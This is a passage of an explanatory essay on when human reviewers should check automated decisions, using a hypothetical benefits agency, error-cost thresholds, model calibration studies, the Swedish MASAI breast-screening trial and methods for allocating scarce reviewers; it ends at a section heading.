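Under maximin, the agency should review every routine refusal, because the worst case is 14 euros with review and 20 without. This is a strict form of precaution. Under the milder precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration, where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The term "cost-effective" leaves room for a calculation that maximin does not allow.

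The argument for precaution is that the agency knows an unnecessary review wastes about 10 euros, but nobody has measured the harm a wrongful refusal could do. If the agency estimates the cost of an error from recorded harms, it will tend to set it too low, and review limits the damage from that mistake. Comparing expected costs can also favor review, as it did with the 1% chance of a 50,000-euro harm, so the two approaches disagree less than their supporters sometimes suggest.

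The strict version has no natural stopping point. If the worst case is 50,000 euros, maximin favours reviewing a routine refusal at any price up to 400 euros, even if the chance of that worst case is one in a million. A benefits agency that spends money on routine reviews may have less for its helpline or for claimants waiting on a first decision. Reviews also cause delay, which can harm a claimant who needs an answer today. Anyone applying a rule based only on the worst case therefore has to decide whose worst case counts.

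Manski quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas on the same difficulty in research on dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals. Too many false positives lead to over-regulation and too many false negatives to under-regulation, so every setting carries some risk. In his 2009 paper, Manski also criticises placing the burden of proof on whatever is new. He sees no intrinsic reason to give more weight to wrongly adopting an innovation than to wrongly rejecting it.

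Precaution is hard to apply to automated decisions if it puts the burden of proof on whatever is new, because it isn't obvious what counts as new. If caseworkers used to read every refusal, removing them is the innovation, and a precautionary agency would keep them until it had evidence that they weren't needed. If the system has been issuing refusals by itself for five years, adding reviewers is the innovation. Yet the harm to claimants is the same in both agencies. A better reason for putting the burden of proof on less review is that a wrongful refusal can be irreversible, unlike an unnecessary review. That reason doesn't depend on the agency's history, and it weakens as the agency learns more about the harm.

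### Asking for a threshold instead of a price

Doctors also struggle to say how harmful a missed disease is, so some medical researchers use *decision curve analysis*, which doesn't require them to say so directly. It starts from the probability of disease at which a patient or doctor would want to act. As *Extensions to decision curve analysis* explains, a man who would have a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were 20% or more, but not below that, in effect considers a missed cancer four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy. The factor of four is the odds against cancer at his threshold, 80% to 20%.

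The same reasoning applies to human review. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* considers when to send a sample for expert review or a confirmatory tissue test. A 5% threshold implies that a missed cancer is 19 times as bad as an unnecessary referral, while a 30% threshold implies that it is about 2.3 times as bad.

A benefits agency could ask its managers, or a panel of claimants, how many reviews they would accept to correct one wrongful refusal. Each correction takes 125 reviews in the routine group, 25 in the less clear group and about four in the doubtful group. If they would accept 50 but not 125, the agency would review the less clear and doubtful groups but not the routine one. It can decide this without putting a sum of money on a wrongful refusal.

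People will disagree about the cost of an error, so the next step is to plot the benefit of each option at every reasonable threshold. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) suggests labelling the horizontal axis "preference" and recommending an option if it has the highest benefit across the range, because the disagreement then doesn't affect the choice. For the agency, no policy has the highest benefit all the way from 200 to 2,000 euros. But plotting the curves reduces a vague argument about the value of a benefit claim to two narrower questions, whether an error costs more than 250 euros and whether it costs more than 1,250.

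*Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (Millard, Sperrin and colleagues, 2025) shows that averaging the curve to pick the option with the best overall score is valid only under specific assumptions, because the usual measure of benefit uses a different scale of costs at each threshold. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) offers a measure that can be averaged, based on the Brier score. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between predicted probabilities and actual outcomes. The ordinary version averages a model's regret over every possible ratio of costs, including absurd ones. The paper's version covers only a plausible interval, such as thresholds from 5% to 20%.

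Liu and Zhou (2010) used intervals at an earlier stage, when training a model. Given only a lower and an upper limit for the cost of an error, their method did better than standard ones that used the lowest, mean or highest cost. This is consistent with the result that a risk-neutral agency needs only the mean, because that result applies to choosing what to do once the agency has calibrated error probabilities, whereas Liu and Zhou were building the model that makes the predictions.

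### Does every threshold put a price on a right?

Many lawyers and campaigners would reject any attempt to weigh wrongful refusals against the cost of review. A claimant who meets the legal conditions is entitled to the benefit. On this view, an official who leaves seven wrongful refusals a day uncorrected because correcting them would cost 1,250 euros each has misunderstood the job. Valuing the harm in euros can also be unjust, since estimates based on what people would pay to avoid a harm give less weight to people with little money.

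Economists typically reply that any limit on review implies a price for an error. An agency that reviews its less clear refusals but not its routine ones is acting as if an error costs between 250 and 1,250 euros, whether or not anyone has stated a figure. Reviewing every refusal once also implies a price. After one review of the routine group, about 0.2% of the remaining refusals are still wrong. If a second reviewer would catch 80% of those, an agency that stops at one review is acting as if an error costs less than about 6,200 euros.

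Declining to estimate how serious each kind of error is can also lead to using a worse estimate by default. Flores and colleagues point out that judging a model by its accuracy treats all errors as equally serious. In criminal sentencing, that makes wrongful imprisonment no worse than wrongful release, which conflicts with most legal and ethical traditions. Yet accuracy was the most common measure in the papers they examined from two of three machine-learning conferences in 2024.

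The arithmetic in this reply is correct, but the agency may review 300 cases a day because that is how many its staff can manage. In that case, the implied price reflects the agency's budget rather than the cost of a wrongful refusal. Even if the agency acts as if an error costs 400 euros, that doesn't make the figure defensible.

A right can also be treated as a limit instead of a price. Parliament could decide, for example, that no more than 0.5% of the refusals in any group may be wrong after review. If the price of a review doubled to 20 euros, an agency that valued an error at 500 euros would no longer gain anything by reviewing its less clear refusals, while an agency bound by the limit would have to pay the higher price or stop automating those refusals.

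A limit set openly in law protects each claimant from a later recalculation by the agency, which a price on errors does not. Economists can reply that whoever chose a limit of 0.5% over 0.1% presumably considered the expense, and it is true that legislators do. The EU's two-person rule for biometric matches, which has an exception for policing and border control, is a limit of this kind.

Implied prices are most useful for comparing an organisation's own policies. Suppose the agency spends 400 euros on checking staff travel claims for each 100-euro error it prevents, but will not spend 1,250 euros to correct a wrongful refusal that may cause someone to lose their home. People can see that something is wrong without believing that a home has a price. On who should set the value, Manski cites the economist Paul Samuelson, who thought that economists should work out the consequences of value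 judgements and leave the judgements themselves to society. In a benefits agency, the legislature or a minister would then set the price or the limit, and the team that runs the software would work out how many refusals to review.

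## Can a model's own uncertainty decide which cases people see?

Even after a minister has set the price of an error, the agency's software team needs an error probability for each refusal. The running example assumed these probabilities, but in practice the team has to estimate them without having a caseworker read each file, since that would already be a review.

### Four sources of error probabilities

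The easiest estimate of uncertainty to get is the model's own *confidence*. Many systems calculate a probability for every possible answer, so a 97% probability for "refuse" implies a 3% chance of error. With a language model, a developer can either read the probabilities it assigns to the words it produces or ask it to state a percentage. Asking works even when the company that runs the model hides the probabilities.

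The team can also train several models, or ask one model the same question several times, and treat a case as doubtful if the answers differ. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026), an audit of an Apple language model that runs on users' own devices, found that comparing five answers to the same question picked out errors better than any signal from a single answer, on both factual questions and reasoning problems. The model's stated confidence was much less useful because it averaged about 99% and so barely distinguished between answers. However, generating the extra answers takes more computation.

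The team can also train a separate model to predict the system's errors, using past cases where the right answer is known and the system's mistakes are marked. This model can use confidence, disagreement and anything else in the file, but it needs enough known errors to learn from.

Finally, the team can measure how far a case is from the training data. A system trained on claims from salaried employees may give a wrong answer with high confidence for someone who is paid by the catch on a fishing boat. The team can set a rule based on distance, such as treating the decision on any very unusual case as at least 50% likely to be wrong, although distance itself isn't a probability.

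### Why good ranking is not enough

An estimate ranks cases well if wrong decisions tend to get higher error probabilities than right ones. The usual measure is AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong decision has a higher estimate than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than random ranking, and 1 is perfect. The estimates for the invented agency's three groups have an AUC of about 0.80.

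*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a model whose confidence always equals its overall accuracy has no calibration error, yet its confidence can't separate right answers from wrong ones. The agency would be doing the same if it gave every refusal an error probability of 3.45%. That figure is correct on average, but using it for every refusal would reduce the agency's gain from review by more than half.

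Suppose the system ranks the refusals correctly but understates every error probability by a factor of three. It gives the groups 0.33%, 1.67% and 10%, and the AUC is still 0.80. But at an error cost of 500 euros the threshold for review is 2.5%, so the agency stops reviewing the less clear refusals and loses 2,500 euros a day. If the system overstates the probabilities threefold instead, it gives the routine refusals 3%, so the agency reviews them too and loses 4,200 euros a day on reviews that aren't worth their cost.

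A cost threshold compares the estimate with a fixed number, so the size of the estimate has to be accurate. An agency that always reviewed the 300 highest-ranked refusals could ignore both distortions.

A team can use past cases to correct a system's error estimates. If 5% of the refusals with an estimated 1.67% chance of error turn out to be wrong, the team can replace 1.67% with 5%. This *recalibration* can't help a system that is bad at ranking cases by their chance of error, and it requires many past cases when the threshold for review is low.

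### A better error predictor that cost more

Yu and colleagues tested whether a more elaborate error predictor lowers costs in their study of the Columbia River. The system combines three models to predict from weather and river-flow measurements whether the water will be above 18°C. They trained it on days before 2011, kept 2011–2014 for calibration, and tested it on 1,208 days from 2015 onwards, all in the August–November migration season. A missed warm day costs 100 times as much as a review, and a false alarm costs 3 times as much as a review. The reviewers in this part of the study are simulated and never wrong.

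The error predictor used six kinds of signal, including confidence, disagreement between models and distance from the training data. It ranked errors slightly better than confidence alone, with an AUC of 0.889 against 0.869, but took considerably more resources to use.

| Policy | Days reviewed | Cost per day, in reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Accept every prediction | 0% | about 2.6 |
| No review, but warn whenever the expected cost favours a warning | 0% | 0.596 |
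| Review by learned error predictor | 44.0% | 0.567 |
| Review by plain confidence | 31.0% | 0.416 |
| Review every day | 100% | 1.000 |

The learned predictor sent more days to review and still let slightly more harm through. Excluding the cost of reviews, the harm from errors was 0.127 a day under the learned predictor and 0.106 under plain confidence. The likely reason is that a prediction of safe water needs review if its error probability is above 1%, and the predictor had too little evidence to tell a risk of 0.5% from one of 2%. It had learned from 1,195 past days, of which only about 98 were errors. An AUC averages over all cases, including many where a small mistake in the estimate wouldn't change the decision.

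Hiring reviewers may add little beyond what changing the automatic answer can achieve. In the second row of the table, that change alone, with no reviewers, achieved nearly as much as the learned predictor did with 44% of days reviewed.

Yu and colleagues repeated the comparison with 12 other prediction models, and the learned predictor had a lower cost than plain confidence for six of the 13. For a model they had deliberately made overconfident, it cut the cost from 1.478 to 0.566. They then trained a much simpler predictor on the same past cases, using only the model's confidence and its answer. This did about as well on average as the version with all six signals. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from recalibrating confidence separately for each answer, and a team should probably try that before it builds anything more complicated.

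The river is a fairly easy test. A model given only the month was right on 94.1% of days, compared with 92.7% for the main system. The costs are also illustrative, but the finding that better ranking can cost more doesn't depend on their exact values.

### When every case looks unfamiliar

Yu and colleagues also tested the system, without retraining it, at ten other river stations, where it was wrong on 33.6% to 82.8% of days. Their policy included a check for unfamiliar data, which raised the estimated error probability to at least 50% for any day further from the training data than 95% of the training days. The check flagged every day at all ten stations, so the policy sent every case to human review.

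With perfect reviewers, sending all days to review costs exactly one review per day. This was the cheapest option at eight stations. At the other two, a method that had learned when to defer was cheaper. Using the system's confidence alone to choose cases sent only 8.2–35.6% of days to review and was never the cheapest option, because the system was so often wrong without being uncertain.

Reviewing everything was worthwhile only because the simulated reviewers never made mistakes and there were always enough of them. When they were right 95% of the time and had to check exactly half of the days, the policy cost 1.773 a day, compared with 1.778 for plain confidence and 1.865 for no review. The check detected that the new rivers were unfamiliar, but it could not identify the days on which errors were most likely.

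An agency that extended its system to a new kind of benefit could expect something similar. It would have to review nearly every claim for that benefit until it had enough of them to recalibrate. If it didn't have the staff for that, it should delay the launch. A distance check would also miss a change in the eligibility rules, because the claims would look the same as before even though the right answers had changed.

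### How reliable is a language model's stated confidence?

Agencies that use language models will be inclined to ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage, since this takes only one extra line in the instructions. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan et al., 2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions, using an analysis plan registered in advance. The models' average stated confidence was 88%, but only 79% of their answers were correct.

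The models were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, which the average doesn't show. Psychologists find the same pattern in people. When the models were asked to guess someone's age at death to within a year, their average confidence was 34.2%, but their true chance of being right was 9.6%. On school-level science questions, most models were right more often than their stated confidence implied. On the lifespan task, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was about 4 percentage points for models built to reason at length, compared with 15 for the others.

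Miscalibration does the most harm when it moves cases across the threshold for review. For a benefits agency, overconfidence on hard cases may therefore do less harm than underconfidence on routine ones. Suppose the system estimates a 15% chance of error for doubtful refusals when the true rate is 30%, and 3% for routine refusals when the true rate is 1%. The agency still reviews every doubtful refusal, because 15% is far above the threshold, but it also reviews 700 routine refusals unnecessarily, because 3% is above the threshold too.

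ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 more recent models 200 multiple-choice questions, some of them unanswerable without having been in a particular place. They used the Brier score, which is lower for better estimates and rewards good ranking as well as calibration. Choosing at random among four options and always stating 25% would score 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse than that.

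The two best-calibrated models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer who had one minute per question and internet access. The study emphasises that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, but the gap between the top two is too small to show in three decimal places. The differences further down matter more for anyone choosing a model. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, worse than Google's previous generation, so an agency that switches to a newer and cheaper model may find that its old threshold no longer works.

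Labs have released stronger models since both studies, and these may well be better calibrated. But neither study used anything like benefit claims, so an agency would still have to measure calibration on its own cases.

### Routing by score in a public-service task

Yorke came closer to an agency's situation in the November 2026 study of GPT-4o and parliamentary questions, in which a single review rule flagged anywhere from 0.9% to 41.0% of outputs. The outputs left unflagged are as much a part of the problem as the number of flags.

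Under the main set-up, the rule flagged the 36.0% of outputs that scored below 0.99. Among the rest, 83.6% matched the topic that human coders had chosen, but at least 99% should have matched if the score were a calibrated probability. The score was much better at ranking the outputs than at estimating how likely they were to match. By subtraction, only about 45% of the flagged outputs matched, so a reviewer would have found many to correct. But about 126 of the roughly 365 mismatches would have gone through unread.

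When the model was instructed to reason step by step, the rule flagged very few outputs. Of the unflagged outputs, 68.7% matched, compared with 68.5% of all outputs, so review would have been almost useless.

Sending people only the questions on which the model's answers disagreed would have missed many of the errors. Yorke ran the main set-up five times without changes, and the label varied on only 65 of the 1,200 questions, although roughly 30% of the labels were wrong by the human coders' standard. The model was running at the setting that minimises random variation, so repeated answers had little chance to differ. The eight set-ups disagreed with one another on 291 questions, but on another 191 they all gave the same label and the human coders had chosen a different one.

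Yorke is cautious about these results because the routing was hypothetical and no reviewer looked at the flagged outputs. The experiment covers one task and one fairly old model, and Yorke's method of extracting the scores may have distorted the step-by-step result. The human labels are also debatable. For example, the coders put an MP's question about a women's refuge in financial crisis under law and crime, while three of the set-ups put it under social welfare. Some of the 191 shared "errors" are probably reasonable readings. Still, the result shows that a score of 0.99 can't be treated as a 1% chance of error without checking.

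### The Swedish breast screening trial

The best evidence that a risk score can direct human attention well comes from medicine. In European breast screening, two radiologists usually read every scan, although radiologists are scarce and almost all the women screened have no cancer. The MASAI trial in Sweden tested whether an AI risk score could determine which scans need a second reader.

Between April 2021 and December 2022, 105,934 women at four sites in south-west Sweden took part in a randomized trial. After each woman's scan, software assigned her to AI-supported reading or ordinary double reading. The women didn't know which group they were in, but the radiologists did. Before each session, the radiologists rolled a die to decide which group's scans to read.

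In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues used an AI to score each scan from 1 to 10, set so that about a tenth of scans would get each score. The score is therefore a ranking rather than an error probability. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The trial didn't use a cost threshold. For scores of 8 and above, the AI also marked suspicious areas, which the radiologists looked at only after reading the scan without the marks.

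Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* that 7.2% of scans in the full trial scored 10. Another 0.7% got no score, mostly because the software failed, and went to ordinary double reading. That is a sensible default, since a missing score doesn't mean the risk is low.

| | AI-supported reading | Ordinary double reading |
|---|---|---|
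| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Scan readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women called back for tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

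Radiologists did 44.2% fewer readings and found 76 more cancers, an increase of 29%, with almost the same number of false alarms. Some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm, since 23 of them had not spread into surrounding tissue, but none of those 23 was of the lowest grade.

The trial's main outcome was the rate of *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years. These include the false negatives that no reviewer acted on. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *Lancet*, 2026) reports the final result, in which the rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of at most 20%, and the upper end of the interval was an 18% increase, so the AI-supported method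 passed fairly narrowly.

ecancer's *AI supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* presents this as a 12% reduction. The rates amount to 82 cancers against 93, and a difference that small could easily be chance. The trial shows that cutting the total number of readings by 44% did not make interval cancers much more common, and it leaves open whether they became rarer.

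The AI both chose the number of readers and showed them its score and marks. Lång and colleagues hoped that knowing the score would make radiologists more alert to cancer in high-risk scans and less prone to false alarms in low-risk ones. The trial can't separate the effect of showing this information from the effect of changing the number of readers, so an organisation that copied only the routing might not get the same results. All the readings took place at one centre, with mostly experienced radiologists and one AI product.

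The radiologists didn't simply follow the score. The AI flagged the riskiest 1.2% of scans for callback unless they were obvious false positives, and the radiologists called back only 38.9% of those women.

### How much could go unread?

At least one person read every scan in the trial. Lång and colleagues' earlier analysis of the first 80,000 women gives an idea of what would happen if no one read the low-risk scans.

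| AI score | Scans | Radiologists per scan | Cancers found | Scans per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 1 | 6 | about 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 1 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 2 | 208 | 14 |

If radiologists had not read the scans that scored 1 to 7, they would have saved about two thirds of the remaining work and missed six of the 244 cancers found. By the reasoning behind a cost threshold, those scans are worth reading only if finding one cancer is worth the work of about 5,000 readings, or 100 hours at the 50 readings an hour that Lång and colleagues assume.

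But the table contains only the cancers that radiologists found. Lång and colleagues cite earlier studies of the same AI version in which 87–90% of the cancers found at screening scored 10, but only 45% of the interval cancers did. More than half of the cancers that people missed were therefore in scans that would now get a single reader. A count of MASAI's interval cancers by risk score would be a better basis for deciding whether to drop the remaining reader than the six cancers in the table.

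Other trials have tested different arrangements. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, describes ScreenTrustCAD, in which one radiologist plus AI found at least as many cancers as two radiologists, and AI alone found nearly as many. The review advises against averaging these results with MASAI's because the trials were designed to answer different questions. England launched a much larger trial in November 2026, which will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

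### Confident errors and random samples

Under every scheme in this section, nobody reviews a wrong decision if the system estimated a low probability of error. Reviewers can't detect these errors from the cases they do see. If the error rate among the agency's routine refusals rose from 1% to 4%, its reviewers would keep reading the same 300 doubtful and less clear cases and would not notice the increase.

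Better uncertainty signals reduce the number of confident errors but don't eliminate them. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) examined cases in which a language model gives the same wrong answer every time. All four kinds of error detector it tested did much worse on these errors than on inconsistent ones, including detectors that don't rely on comparing answers. A casual look at the output won't help much either. In the audit of Apple's model, a classifier that used only what a user can see had an AUC of 0.55 for spotting confident errors, hardly better than chance.

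MASAI could count its confident errors because a missed cancer is usually discovered eventually and Sweden has a cancer registry. A wrongly refused claimant may just give up, so the agency has to look for these errors by reviewing a random sample of the refusals that its threshold would not send to a person.

Suppose the agency reviews 20 randomly chosen routine refusals a day for 15 working days. With a catch rate of 80%, reviewers should find about 2.4 errors in these 300 cases if the true error rate is 1%, or 9.6 if it is 4%. If the agency investigates when they find six or more, it would have roughly a 4% chance of a false alarm and a 92% chance of noticing a rise to 4%. At an error rate of 1%, the sample costs 120 euros a day more than the harm it prevents, while failing to notice a rate of 4% costs 4,200 euros a day.

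Large failures show up much sooner. In Yorke's main set-up, an afternoon spent checking a random sample of 50 unflagged outputs would have been enough to show that the threshold was wrong. The sample would have contained about eight mismatches, compared with at most 0.5 expected if the score had been calibrated.

The sample has to be random. If reviewers pick the least certain of the unflagged cases, they will find more errors but learn little about the confident ones. They also need to check sampled cases more thoroughly than usual, preferably before they see the system's answer. If they caught only 40% of errors, an error rate of 4% would look like 1.6%, and the agency would wrongly conclude that it was below the threshold. The US Labor Department's investigators, who rebuild each sampled claim from verified data, set a good example.

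The average error rate can be low even if the system always gets a small group wrong. If seven routine claimants a day had an unusual form of income and the system wrongly refused all of them, the error rate for the whole routine group would rise only to about 2%, still below the threshold. The 300 sampled cases would include about three of these claimants. The agency could find such groups by sampling each type of claim separately, but it would need more reviews to estimate each type's error rate as precisely as the overall rate.

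Sampling also does little for claimants, since at 20 cases a day it would correct fewer than one of the 35 wrongful routine refusals the agency issues in a normal week. It is useful because the team can use the results to keep recalibrating the estimates and to see when the threshold leaves too many cases unread.

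## What changes when there are too few reviewers?

If an error costs 500 euros, the agency should review 300 refusals a day, which takes 100 hours of work. Suppose it has staff for only 100 reviews. It then has to skip 200 refusals that are worth reviewing, and it can't use the break-even error probability of 2.5% to choose which ones.

### Ranking cases by expected saving

The day's total expected saving is the sum of the expected savings from each review, so the agency does best by reviewing the cases with the largest expected savings. If it reviewed a case with an expected saving of 20 euros and skipped one with 120, swapping them would add 100 euros to the total and take no extra time. It can keep swapping until every case it reviews has an expected saving at least as large as that of every case it skips.

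With a fixed budget, the agency should therefore sort the cases by expected saving and review them in order, starting with the largest. It stops when its reviewers run out of time, or earlier if the next review would save less than it costs.

With 100 reviews a day, the agency checks all 50 doubtful refusals and 50 of the 250 less clear ones. These contain an expected 17.5 errors, of which reviewers correct 14. A random 100 refusals would contain an expected 3.45 errors, of which reviewers would correct about 2.8. After subtracting the cost of the reviews, the agency gains 6,000 euros a day by ranking the refusals and 380 euros by choosing them at random.

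All the less clear refusals have the same estimated error probability, so the agency has to choose 50 of them at random. *Auditing the Judge* (2026), a study of how to select language-model answers for checking, breaks ties the same way. It also points out that only the order of the scores matters when the number of reviews is fixed.

The advantage of ranking depends on how well the scores separate the cases. *Allocate Marginal Reviews to Borderline Papers Using LLM Comparative Ranking* (2026) considers a conference with 30,000 submissions and enough reviewers to give 9,000 of them an extra review. If a language model chooses the papers, an estimated 41% of the extra reviews go to papers that really are borderline, compared with 30% by chance. An extra review of a borderline paper improves the decision 2.4% of the time, so targeting the 9,000 reviews corrects only about 24 more decisions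 than assigning them at random.

### When the likeliest error is not the best one to check

If errors differ in cost, the agency should consider both the likelihood of an error and the size of the loss when deciding which refusals to review first. Suppose that half of the claimants in each group would lose 200 euros from a wrongful refusal and half would lose 2,000, and the agency knows how much each would lose. A less clear refusal with 2,000 euros at stake has an expected harm of 100 euros, compared with 60 euros for a doubtful refusal with 200 at stake.

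The best 100 refusals to review are then 25 doubtful ones and 75 less clear ones, all affecting people with more to lose. Reviewers would correct 9 errors a day instead of 14, but prevent 18,000 euros of harm instead of 15,400. Calibration matters again because the agency multiplies probabilities by costs. If the system gave doubtful refusals a 60% probability of error instead of 30%, a doubtful refusal with 200 euros at stake would wrongly rank above a less clear one with 2,000.

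The catch rate can also differ between cases. If the doubtful files lack the documents needed to settle them, reviewers might correct only 10% of the errors there. Each review would then save 15 euros, less than the 20 euros saved in the less clear group.

Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, tested this idea on 720 answers to questions about financial tables and scientific claims. Half of the answers were wrong, mostly because the researchers had altered them. There was time to review 144 answers. One queue ranked answers by estimated risk alone, and the other ranked them by risk multiplied by the seriousness of the error and how easily a reviewer could repair it.

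Both queues contained almost as many wrong answers as possible. A reviewer could repair about 43 of those in the risk queue from the available evidence, compared with about 102 in the other queue. But the other queue left more of the serious errors unreviewed. It included nearly all the wrong numbers, which are easy to fix, and none of the answers that overstated the scope of a finding.

The errors were artificial, and the measure didn't count the benefit of blocking an answer that nobody could correct. A benefits reviewer who can't settle a case can still delay the refusal and ask for more documents. An agency that ranked cases only by how easy they were to correct would tend to neglect claimants with complicated lives.

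When review time is scarce, the agency should rank cases by the saving per minute. Reviewing a doubtful refusal saves 120 euros in 20 minutes, or 6 euros a minute, while reviewing a less clear one saves 1 euro a minute. If doubtful refusals took three hours each, they would save only 67 cents a minute and should come second. Park and colleagues note that this ranking is not always optimal when cases can't be split, because the time left over may be too short for the next case. With dozens of short reviews a day, the loss is small.

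### What one more reviewer is worth

If an error costs 500 euros and each reviewer checks 24 cases a day, the agency's first two reviewers would check only doubtful refusals, and each would save the agency 2,640 euros a day after review costs. The third would check the two remaining doubtful refusals, then other cases, and save 440 euros. The fourth to twelfth would each save 240 euros, and the thirteenth would run out of cases worth reviewing halfway through the day.

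Returns diminish because cases are ranked, so each new reviewer gets cases ranked below those already being reviewed. Economists call the value of one more unit of a scarce resource its *shadow price*. When the agency has 100 reviews a day, the shadow price of a review is 20 euros, because one more would save that much. The agency should therefore be willing to pay up to 20 euros for an extra review, for example in overtime, instead of the usual 10.

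An unknown error cost that is the same for everyone leaves the ranking unchanged, but it makes an enormous difference to the number of reviewers the agency should hire:

| Cost of a wrongful refusal | Refusals worth reviewing a day | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 200 euros | 50 | 2.1 |
| 500 euros | 300 | 12.5 |
| 2,000 euros | 1,000 | 41.7 |

The team that runs the queue can therefore start work without settling what an error costs, but whoever sets the staffing budget needs an estimate of that cost. At the mean estimate of 1,100 euros, the agency should still review 300 refusals, so planning for 12 or 13 reviewers would be reasonable.

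The agency could pay for a better error predictor instead of hiring more reviewers. Doubling its reviews from 100 to 200 a day would raise the number of corrected errors from 14 to 18. The agency could also correct 18 errors with the original 100 reviews if a predictor could split the less clear refusals into 50 with a 15% chance of error and 200 with a 2.5% chance. That predictor would be worth about as much as four extra reviewers because it would replace the additional 100 reviews.

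*The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025) compares expanding capacity with improving prediction in programmes that screen people to find those in most need. When a programme can screen far fewer people than it is looking for, a small increase in capacity helps much more than a small improvement in prediction. Capacity also helps more when predictions explain about 20% of the differences between people and the programme can screen roughly as many people as it is looking for, which the paper considers typical of current systems. The agency has nearly three reviews for every error, so better prediction may help more there. The choice also depends on what each improvement would cost.

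### Assigning cases to reviewers with different skills

Reviewers differ in how many errors they catch, and the best one can't check everything. Suppose the agency must divide 24 doubtful and 24 less clear refusals between two reviewers, who can each take 24. The senior reviewer catches 90% of the errors in doubtful refusals and 85% in less clear ones. The junior reviewer catches 60% and 80%.

The senior reviewer is better at both kinds of case, but has a much larger advantage on the doubtful refusals. If the senior takes those and the junior takes the rest, they prevent 3,720 euros of harm. If they swap, they prevent 2,670 euros. The agency should therefore compare how much better one reviewer is than the other on each case, rather than who is better overall.

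*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to do this with unequal error costs and a workload limit for each person. Most of the team worked at Feedzai, which makes fraud-detection software. In their system, one model estimates the chance that an application is fraudulent, and another estimates the chance that a particular analyst would decide it correctly. A solver then assigns cases in batches, maximising the expected number of correct decisions without exceeding anyone's workload limit. Both models account for unequal error costs by giving more weight to expensive mistakes in training.

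Earlier methods usually needed every analyst's opinion on every training case, and few companies have that data. This method needs only one analyst's decision per case because it trains a single model of the whole team.

The test used a public dataset of a million synthetic bank account applications based on anonymised real ones. Fraudulent applications made up 1.1% of the dataset. An alert model flagged suspicious applications, and nine simulated analysts and a second model then split the alerts about equally. The analysts' error rates varied with the details of the application. In the central scenarios, a missed fraud cost about 17.5 times as much as rejecting an honest customer.

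| How the alerts were decided | Cost per 100 alerts, stricter alert model | Cost per 100 alerts, looser alert model |
|---|---|---|
| Reject every application | 4.79 | 5.27 |
| Model alone | 4.58 | 4.01 |
| Random assignment | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Earlier deferral method | 3.63 | 3.55 |
| Alves and colleagues' method | 3.4 | 3.19 |

Costs are measured in units of one missed fraud. The stricter alert model wrongly flagged 5% of honest applications, and the looser one flagged 15%. Alves and colleagues report an average cost reduction of 8.4% across all six scenarios. Their method was significantly better than the earlier method in five of them. In the sixth, it did no better than random assignment. The system could not predict which analysts would be right in that scenario, so it had little basis for choosing between them.

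Simulated analysts don't get tired or resent their caseload, as real ones might. Alves and colleagues worry that a system that assigns cases to analysts could send the hardest ones to the most skilled analyst, whose error rate would then look worse than a colleague's. They suggest giving every analyst some randomly chosen cases and judging performance on those. An agency would need these random assignments anyway to find out which kinds of cases each analyst handles well.

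Most later methods with workload limits still learn people's skills from past records. Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026), in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, instead learn them while assigning the work. They prove that the best policy gives each person a shadow price and assigns each case to the person whose expected accuracy on it, minus their shadow price, is highest.

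The same form works when savings are measured in euros. The senior reviewer prevents 45 euros more harm than the junior one on a doubtful refusal, and 1.25 euros more on a less clear refusal. If the agency prices the senior's time 20 euros above the junior's, the senior reviews the doubtful refusals and the junior reviews the others.

Wu and colleagues' method sets the penalty for assigning cases to each person as it goes. It keeps a running count for each person, which rises when that person gets more than their share of cases and falls otherwise, and uses this count as the penalty. In tests on bank customers, exam questions and images, including some that a human had labelled, the method made fewer errors than random assignment at every division of the workload they report. But learning people's strengths while assigning cases adds errors. With two models sharing a set of medical images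 equally, about 23% of answers were wrong, compared with 16% under an optimistic benchmark that learned everyone's strengths from the test cases themselves and had no workload limits.

The method also relies on learning the right answer immediately after each decision, but a benefits agency rarely learns it at all unless someone reviews the case.

### When cases have to wait

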